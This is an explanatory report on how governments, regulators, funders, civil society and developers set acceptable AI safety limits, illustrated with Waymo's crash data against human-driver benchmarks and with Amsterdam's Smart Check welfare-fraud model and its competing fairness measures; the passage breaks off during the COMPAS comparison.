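# How governments, funders, civil society and developers define acceptable AI safety performance

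## What it means to call an AI system safe enough, and who says so

Engineers and regulators call an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe enough when the harm it is likely to do falls within what someone with the authority to decide has agreed to tolerate. Such a system can still do harm. Self-driving cars will sometimes crash, and software that screens welfare claims will sometimes flag an honest claimant. Public regulators settled long ago how much failure to allow in aviation and nuclear power, but no comparable agreement exists for AI. Governments have written some of the rules and developers have written others, while funders and civil society groups press for rules of their own.

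### A metric, a limit and a decision

People who argue about whether a system is safe are often arguing about different things. A metric is a measured quantity, such as crashes per million miles. It becomes a criterion for judging safety only when somebody sets a limit for it. An acceptance criterion combines a measure, a limit and a way of checking to determine which results are good enough to allow a system's use. A person or an institution must still decide whether to use the system.

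Suppose a hospital tests a program that looks for tumours on chest scans and finds that it misses 4 tumours in every 100. The hospital's managers would allow up to 6, because its own radiologists miss about 6. A patients' group would allow no more than 2, because a missed tumour can kill. Another trial would not settle this, because both sides accept the result of the first. Even if they agreed on a limit, the hospital could reject a program that met it but cost too much, or use one that failed on condition that a radiologist also read every scan.

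A threshold is a point fixed in advance, beyond which the people in charge must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold defines that point by the probability and severity of harm. In American aviation, for instance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold defines the point by what a model can do, such as give usable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon, and usually comes with a list of the safeguards the model then needs.

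Companies that build frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, rely mostly on capability thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains that evaluators can test what a model does far more reliably than anyone can estimate the odds of a disaster for which there is little past data. But capability is only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared for them. The paper recommends that a company first set a risk threshold, then work out which capabilities would breach it, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. It also notes that OpenAI's 2023 safety framework used the term "risk thresholds" for what were really capability thresholds.

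A limit also needs a scope, because a number that looks stricter may simply cover less. Aviation regulators measure risk per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators measure it per reactor-year. American rocket launches once had to meet a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

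*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the usual distinction between inherent risk, which exists before safeguards are added, and residual risk, which remains once they are in place. A developer can therefore describe a model as dangerous in itself but acceptable as released without contradiction, provided the safeguards work.

### Four tests from older industries

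One long-standing test requires a new system to be no worse than what it replaces. European transport regulators call it GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a legal version to medical devices, described in its *510(k) Premarket Notification*, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is "as safe and effective, that is, substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by June 2024, 924 came through this route, according to *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*. The hospital's scan reader would also pass, with 4 misses against the radiologists' 6.

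Comparing a new device with an older one does not establish whether the older one was any good, or whether patients fare better with the new one. The same review found that manufacturers had tested only 33 of 717 radiology devices prospectively, meaning in studies planned ahead and run on new cases. A later review, covering devices authorised up to December 2025, is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The comparison can also be loose. Of 24 AI devices for intensive care that the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones, *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* identifies three that were compared with devices for different conditions, body parts or types of image.

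Ziosi and colleagues raise a further problem with repeated comparisons of frontier models. Developers measure a new model against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release passes by adding only a little risk compared with the one before, total risk can rise substantially without any release failing. Koessler and colleagues also see a perverse incentive, since a company that includes its rivals' models in the baseline can use their recklessness to excuse its own.

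A regulator can instead set an absolute limit, which applies whatever the system replaces. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), put the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has to live with the risk for society's wider benefit. HSE considers a risk of around 1 in a million broadly acceptable. The reasoning is that everyone has a right to some minimum of protection, however much others would benefit from the risk.

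A fixed limit on risk takes no account of cost, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concedes that such limits can push officials towards worst-case assumptions and disproportionately expensive safety measures. An average below the limit can also hide people at much higher risk. In the late 1990s the British public's risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, well below the limit, but HSE still took enforcement action because landlords who skipped cheap safety checks were putting their tenants in far more danger. For frontier AI, the more basic problem is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably enough to compare it with a limit, and a company subject to a limit has a strong incentive to underestimate.

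British law takes cost into account through a third test, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces the test to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment against the National Coal Board. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the money, time and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. In HSE's example, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not. The test deliberately favours safety, so the law may require a precaution even when it costs more than its benefit is worth in money. If a second reader would reduce the hospital's misses from 4 to 2 at modest expense, the hospital must provide one, even though the program already outperforms its radiologists.

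HSE admits that "there is no simple formula" for this. Its inspectors mostly compare what they find with recognised good practice, which regulators, employers and unions work out together over time. New technologies have little established good practice to compare against. The test is also hard to apply when the possible harm is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) considers an AI model with a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The severity then looks infinite, and the paper offers ALARP as a way to make the problem manageable. This is doubtful, because no precaution is ever grossly disproportionate to an unlimited loss. A developer who applied the test literally could never stop adding precautions and release the model.

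The last and broadest test is to approve a system if its expected benefits exceed its expected costs, including harms. Maritime regulators have tried to quantify this test using aviation, which has good statistics and a strong safety record. They used company revenue to estimate aviation's benefit to society, calculated the benefit per death, and applied that ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that the method would transfer to AI, because much of AI's benefit, such as basic scientific discoveries, may never appear in company revenue.

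Cost-benefit analysis also does not account for who gains and who gets hurt. Faster results for thousands of the hospital's patients might outweigh a few missed tumours, even though the patients with those tumours would gain nothing. HSE adds that the method sets no upper limit on risk and leaves out the belief that some hazards are wrong whatever their benefits. Its own framework combines the tests. Above the absolute limit, HSE rules an activity out except in exceptional circumstances. In the wide range below that limit, people may take the risk for its benefits as long as they keep it ALARP. Near the bottom of the scale, inspectors usually ask for little further action.

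### Why a measurement cannot settle the limit

Each of these tests requires someone to choose a comparator, draw a line, decide what counts as gross, or put a price on a life, and measurement alone cannot settle that choice. HSE describes its own lines as the outcome of "much deliberation and negotiation" and says that a risk one society finds unacceptable may be tolerable in another, or in wartime. Its limit for large industrial accidents, under which a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people is intolerable, goes back to a cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Analysts had estimated the danger there and Parliament discussed their reports, but ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgement.

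Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people, in which the acceptable annual chance ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The British limit for transporting dangerous substances was at the lenient end, and a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels was at the strict end. These limits cover different activities, so the gap is not only a difference in values, but no amount of accident data could show which country's limit was right.

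One reply is that acceptability can be measured, because people's behaviour shows which risks they will put up with. Regulators have used this idea, looking at the risks people take when they drive or those society already accepts from a competing industry. This approach still requires a judgement about which risks to compare. A driver chooses to drive and benefits from the trip, while somebody living beside a chemical plant may not have chosen the risk at all. This is partly why HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable", since a society may live with a risk for its benefits even though some of its members would never have agreed to it.

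Public expectations can also lead to stricter regulation than a low risk would suggest. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Deaths in organised adventure activities had been rare, and Britain normally reserved formal licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. Public consultation still backed a licensing scheme, which came into force in 1996, because people expected a very high standard of care from anyone in charge of children.

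For AI, Koessler and colleagues identify three judgements that any limit must contain: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the expense of precautions should count, and whether, under uncertainty, it is worse to block a harmless system or to release a harmful one. Precise figures can make these choices hard to see. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants raised this concern at a meeting held by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Relying on the best available technology does not avoid the choices. The European Commission's first draft of the EU's AI Act told providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible", and *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) objected that in practice a vaguely defined "state of the art" would determine how much risk society bears. The paper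 favoured reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), with civil society having a real say in what "reasonable" means.

### Who decides

Older industries usually have an identifiable person or body that declares a thing safe enough. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures for American aircraft, and manufacturers have to meet it. For autonomous systems under British defence policy, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) defines "acceptably safe" as meeting the safety requirements well enough for the responsible duty holders to sign the system off. Frontier AI developers have largely set their own thresholds, though Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set a limit on risk to society. Governments, funders, civil society and developers now all influence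 what counts as safe enough, and each group is accountable to different people.

Governments answer to voters and to the law. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić et al., 2025) describes regulators as looking for guarantees about safety, ethics, risks to society and legal compliance. But governments disagree about what to allow, both internally and with each other. An industry ministry may want a product on the market that a safety regulator would hold back, and the EU and the United States have set different computing thresholds for regulating models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, while a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

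Funders pay for building, deploying or evaluating a system. Foundations and aid agencies have to show their donors that the money did some good, while investors have to show a return to the people whose capital they manage. A charity that buys a diagnostic tool for clinics may therefore focus on different parts of a trial report than a fund that owns shares in the company that makes the tool.

Civil society means organisations outside government and business that speak for the public or for affected people. They answer to those people, though usually not through elections. The interests of the people they represent can conflict. For example, one technical standard that Ziosi and colleagues cite lists both taxi unions and disability advocates as stakeholders in driverless cars. Driverless cars that give blind people a new way to travel may also put taxi drivers out of work.

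Developers answer to customers and owners, and they care about sales, reputation and staying ahead of competitors as well as safety. Burden and colleagues point out that shared vocabulary can mislead. A developer or regulator runs a "capability evaluation" to find out whether a system is safe to deploy, while a business thinking of adopting the system uses the same term for testing whether it can do a particular job. Developers also disagree about what a threshold is for. In the company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues compare, crossing a threshold leads Meta to withhold a model or halt its development, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. An outsider therefore cannot tell what a company will do next from the fact that its model has crossed a threshold alone.

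## Driverless cars: safer than which driver?

Driverless taxis produce more public safety data than most AI systems, because American operators must report their crashes to the federal government. The largest operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten American cities and sells over 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Regulators, insurers and Waymo mostly measure safety in crashes per mile driven, but they disagree about whose crash rate should be the limit.

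### The competing yardsticks

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to draw up safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. The Department for Transport's consultation paper on those principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats the careful and competent driver as better than average, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired.

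Waymo's safety site compares its cars with the average for all human driving in the same areas, including drunk driving, because the company wants to know how its cars change current road safety. For design and pre-release testing, Waymo uses a stricter model, a driver who is unimpaired and has "eyes on the conflict". It cannot publish a crash rate for that driver because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Mileage data is also missing for Britain's careful and competent driver.

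Germany's approach is the "positive risk balance". An ethics commission appointed by the federal transport ministry concluded in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving. This is stricter than the "no worse than what it replaces" test because it requires an improvement, but the commission did not quantify that improvement. The balance can also be positive while some people end up worse off. The commission partly guarded against this with another rule, that those who create a risk must not sacrifice people who had no part in creating it.

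Insurers measure safety by claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied 25 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Against cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The second comparison matters because some critics, Infobae reports, think that beating a fleet with many old cars mainly proves the value of automatic braking. A drawback of using claims is that they follow liability. If a driver runs into the back of a stationary Waymo, the claim normally goes to that driver's insurer.

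A city deciding whether to let robotaxis replace its cabs might reasonably prefer to compare them with professional drivers. Impact NYC made this comparison for New York and concluded that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of crashes with a serious injury or death. Miller (2026), who writes the transport newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says this finding is wrong. Waymo says no public source gives both crashes and mileage for taxi drivers across a wide range of crash types, so an outsider cannot verify such a comparison.

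### What the public asks for

Members of the public tend to want more than any of these. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked people in China which death rates they would accept. Respondents wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) traced part of this demand in the United States to people's opinion of their own driving. Most drivers think they are safer than average, so a car that is only a little safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves.

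British evidence is less extreme. When the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law, consulted on driverless cars, every respondent agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer. The commissions had offered three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. In a later government consultation, 56% favoured the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, and others doubted the cars could meet this one.

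The Department for Transport also commissioned six workshops in three places, reported in *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. Participants moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and their support rose once they understood that it was higher than average driving. They described good driving mostly in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and seldom in terms of statistics. The consultancy DG Cities found that promising a level of safety above careful and competent could significantly increase public support.

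Most respondents to surveys like these have never used a driverless car, and they may answer differently when offered a cheap ride. Waymo's half a million paid trips a week show that many Americans tolerate its present level of risk, although the pedestrians around those cars had no choice. The head of the association of state highway safety officials, quoted in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, thinks the real problem is a double standard in which the public has expected driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

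### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It takes the human crash rate from state police records and adjusts it to give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The table gives Waymo's results as crash counts, some of them calculated from its percentages.

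| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers over the same miles | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 440 | about 80 | −82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
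| Injury crash between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury crash, one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and chance alone could have made it one or eight. A standard 95% confidence interval for that count gives a reduction of about 85% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, the interval is narrower, at roughly 79% to 85%. Both intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's counts and assume that the human rate is exactly right.

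The human crash rate is less reliable than Waymo's. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Waymo concedes that this national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates, and that its margin of error is hard to determine. Without the adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

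The reported reduction in crashes also depends on how people drive locally. Waymo's rates of injury crashes are similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles, but its reduction relative to human drivers is 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. This is mostly because the human rate it uses for San Francisco is more than twice as high.

The company also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around one and hits somebody else. It does this for consistency with police records, which do not count untouched vehicles either. The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison.

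Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed earlier version of this analysis, covered 56.7 million miles and found no crash type in which Waymo had a significantly higher crash rate than human drivers. The newer figures use the same methods on nearly five times the mileage, but Waymo published them on its website, not in a journal. It also publishes the underlying data so that others can repeat the calculation.

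### What independent researchers found

The most substantial outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. In July 2026 its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in a preprint, *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' reports on 736 driverless and supervised crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one, rather than estimating how many human crashes go unreported. They judged that only 22% would or might have been reported. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they settled the rest by discussion.

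On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower. Some of the finer comparisons involve too few crashes to establish much. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, and the confidence interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

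The institute's study also finds Waymo's cars safer than human drivers, but not always by as much as Waymo claims. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the study's figure for serious injuries, where humans crash about 20 times as often. For all injury crashes, humans crash between five and six times as often, and for all crashes that somebody would report to the police, about three times as often.

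The gap is widest in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's overall crash rate there only 35% lower than the human one, the smallest reduction in any city except Austin, where the estimate was based on two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain part of this. The two human benchmarks for the city also differ about fivefold. The institute's was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles for the wider urban area, while Waymo's is 6.71, after correcting for unreported crashes and giving more weight to the dense districts where its cars work. Waymo has a good reason for each correction, but with benchmarks this far apart, outsiders should treat any single percentage for San Francisco with caution.

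Teoh and colleagues also found that about half of the crashed driverless Waymos had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo replies that its count includes everyone in the crash, inside or outside its car, and that airbag deployments, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar proportion. This is a fair answer, although the institute still considers empty cars one reason for the low injury rate. It also warns that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis add traffic.

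Teoh and colleagues state that beating human drivers does not make a deployment "safe". Their results cover one company's cars on the streets where they drove, and may not carry over to new cities or other operators. Quartz (2026) similarly cautions that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University cited by Infobae, thinks aggregate dashboards could serve as public relations material that plays down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents.

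Waymo says its claim that the cars are safe enough rests on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the company assembles before it releases a new version of the system. The stated goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo sets the acceptance criteria. The company uses crash data afterwards to check whether the process worked, not to prove the claim.

### How many miles would prove it

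Deaths are the harm people fear most and, because they are so rare per mile, the hardest to measure. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far a fleet would have to drive without a death before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher.

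The calculation treats deaths as random events that happen at a constant rate, r, per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−rn). If the true rate were as bad as the human one, a long run without a death would be unlikely, and the fleet has made its case once that chance falls to 5%. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives:

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

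A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take about twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

In 2016 these distances looked out of reach for any test programme. Waymo's cars now cover over 4 million miles a week, according to a Waymo update, so at that pace the fleet would have passed 275 million in early July 2026. But the formula applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another vehicle then hit him. Neither crash suggests bad driving by the Waymo, but Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault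 for both human drivers and its own cars, so a consistent count has to include these two. With two deaths, the required distance rises to about 578 million miles, which would take roughly another year and a half at the current pace with no further deaths.

The national death rate is also a poor match for city streets, since it includes freeways and rural roads. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the areas they studied, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo recorded two, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would record two or fewer about 6% of the time. This rough calculation is consistent with Waymo's statement that it does not yet have enough miles to report deaths separately with statistical significance.

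The formula also assumes that the driver never changes, but Waymo keeps releasing new software and hardware and pools the miles from all versions. More driving cannot remove this problem. Past miles are evidence about the current version only if the updates have not made it worse.

Driverless cars have been involved in too few deaths for a reliable comparison with human drivers, so Waymo has also used simulations. It reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated how its system would have driven in them. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can cover situations too rare to wait for, but Waymo was evaluating its own system.

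Waiting for proof also leads to avoidable deaths if the cars really are safer. Waymo cites a later RAND study, which modelled deployment and found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, relays the objection that a drug company could not skip clinical trial rules by arguing that cancer patients would die anyway. He finds both arguments compelling. The crux is that other road users, unlike patients in a drug trial, have not agreed to take part.

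### Behaviour in Britain, reporting in America

The British government's draft statement of safety principles, published on 17 June 2026, sets no numerical safety target. Respondents had suggested one, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport declined because trials in Britain will cover too few miles to show whether vehicles meet such a target, local collision records are unreliable, and collision figures become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

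The draft's standard is whether a vehicle behaves as a careful and competent driver would. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to weather and dealing safely with emergency services. Officials can test this behaviour in simulation, on a track and on the road before any car carries a passenger. They assume that a fleet of cars that behave this way will achieve the promised crash rate, and the minister's annual report on the fleet will have to show whether they are right.

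The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, but the draft uses "equivalent to". Some respondents thought this unambitious for a machine that never gets tired. The department replied that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that going beyond a planned United Nations regulation with the same benchmark would delay the cars and their safety benefits. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association, BIBA (2026). Until then, Britain has no method for applying the wording of its standard.

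American federal rules set no comparable level of driving performance. Federal vehicle standards mostly cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first this covered almost any physical contact, so the record includes cars that scraped their undersides entering parking lots. A 2025 amendment moved the threshold closer to what human drivers report to the police. Infobae gives a recent count of 797 Waymo crashes in six months. That count is less alarming given the mileage and the fact that 41% of Waymo's reported collisions changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour.

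Companies must report crashes but not the distance they drive. Among the robotaxi operators, only Waymo publishes enough to calculate a crash rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies' cars would pass even the average-driver test. IIHS president David Harkey says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". His researchers want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, place and mode of operation.

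### Harms that the crash rate misses

A driverless car can do harm without hitting anything. In 2023, San Francisco firefighters complained for months that Waymo and Cruise robotaxis were driving into emergency scenes, blocking engines and approaching hoses. One crew broke a Cruise car's window to stop it. By August the fire department had recorded 55 such incidents that year. Delaying a fire engine might lead to a death, but crash rates do not include such delays. Waymo confirms that its statistics count an unexpected stop in the road only if a collision follows.

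City officials could do little except object, because the state licenses driverless cars in California. The state's utilities commission heard the fire chief's complaints but still voted, in August 2023, to let both companies run paid services around the clock. Two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In response, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, later abandoned the robotaxi business. California has since passed a law that, from July 2026, lets police issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to fine.

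School buses raised the same issue in Texas. In the autumn of 2025, the Austin school district recorded about 20 cases of Waymos illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. Waymo refused, saying that it had already updated the software, but the district then recorded more violations. NHTSA opened an investigation, Waymo issued a software recall in December, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry in January 2026. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Parents in Austin complained that, whatever their crash rate, the cars did not always stop for school buses, as a careful driver would.

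The remaining risk also falls unevenly. Passengers choose to ride and get the benefit, while cyclists, pedestrians and other drivers have not chosen to share the road with driverless cars. Waymo's figures suggest that most of these people are safer as well, but the gain is smallest for rear-end collisions, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Under the British draft, the cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Officials in some large American cities have cited traffic disruption and the possible loss of driving jobs as reasons for keeping Waymo out.

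In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened another inquiry. The company said that its car had braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. In this case, Waymo compared its car with a careful driver. Britain has adopted that standard, but Waymo's published crash rates do not test whether its cars meet it.

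## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: which errors count as unfair

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. People disagreed about which of its failures to count, whereas Waymo's supporters and critics agree that a crash is a failure and argue about how many are too many. Whether Smart Check treated groups of applicants equally depended on the measure, and some people who spoke for applicants thought that no measure could justify using it.

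Much of the public evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of an eight-month investigation by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that has examined similar systems in five European countries. The city gave the reporters its code and documents, but privacy law barred it from sharing individual records. The reporters therefore designed tests that city staff ran on the real data, and they received only the totals. They acknowledge that this required some trust and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

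### What the city hoped to improve

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced. Payments may be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

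The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials wanted to open fewer investigations, find a real problem in a higher share of them, and reduce bias compared with caseworkers' screening. They projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. People who receive too much benefit have to pay it back, and according to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), preventing such debts mattered more to the city than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

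Officials also had the national childcare benefits scandal in mind. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles in the benefits system and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. It resigned over the affair in 2021.

Amsterdam chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each fact about an applicant affects the result. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because they can be a proxy for ethnicity.

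The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, which created two problems. If investigators had judged some groups more harshly, the model could learn to do the same. Investigators had also labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", while the city's caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits, so suspicious cases were far more common in the training data than among the people the model would assess.

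The city added several safeguards. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, and told applicants about the model on the application form. They could opt out, but nobody did, according to Çapkurt's 2025 Dutch law journal article, *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*. Staff worked through a six-question checklist before sending a flagged application to an investigator, and a different employee made the final decision about the benefit. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

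### Four ways to count a wrongful flag

A wrongful flag is an application that the model selects for investigation but that turns out not to need it. Comparing groups requires choosing what to divide the number of wrongful flags by. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the city's original model, and they lead to different conclusions about how it treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

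| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share does it flag wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Of everyone in the group, what share does it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who need no investigation, what share does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

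The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of the four measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly.

The city chose the false positive share. Officials reasoned that an unnecessary investigation harms the person investigated, and they wanted to spread that harm evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it had more to do with the efficiency of the model's predictions than with its effect on vulnerable groups. One argument for using it is that if the false discovery rate differs between groups, a flag is stronger evidence against people in one group than in another, so a caseworker who treats all flags alike will treat some people unfairly.

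The city's measure also understates the gap honest applicants face, because it divides wrongful flags by everyone in the group, including people whose applications do need investigation. The false positive rate is the share of honest applicants who are wrongly flagged. By that rate, the original model was 70% more likely to flag an honest non-Dutch applicant than an honest Dutch one. By the city's measure, the gap was about 30%.

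### Why the measures conflict

An American dispute had already shown that these measures can contradict each other. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants who did not reoffend.

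Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the scores were equally reliable for both groups. About 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom the tool rated medium or high risk reoffended. Both sides used correct figures from the same records, but ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe compared the share of flags that were correct, known as the positive predictive value (PPV). The PPV is 100% minus the false discovery rate.

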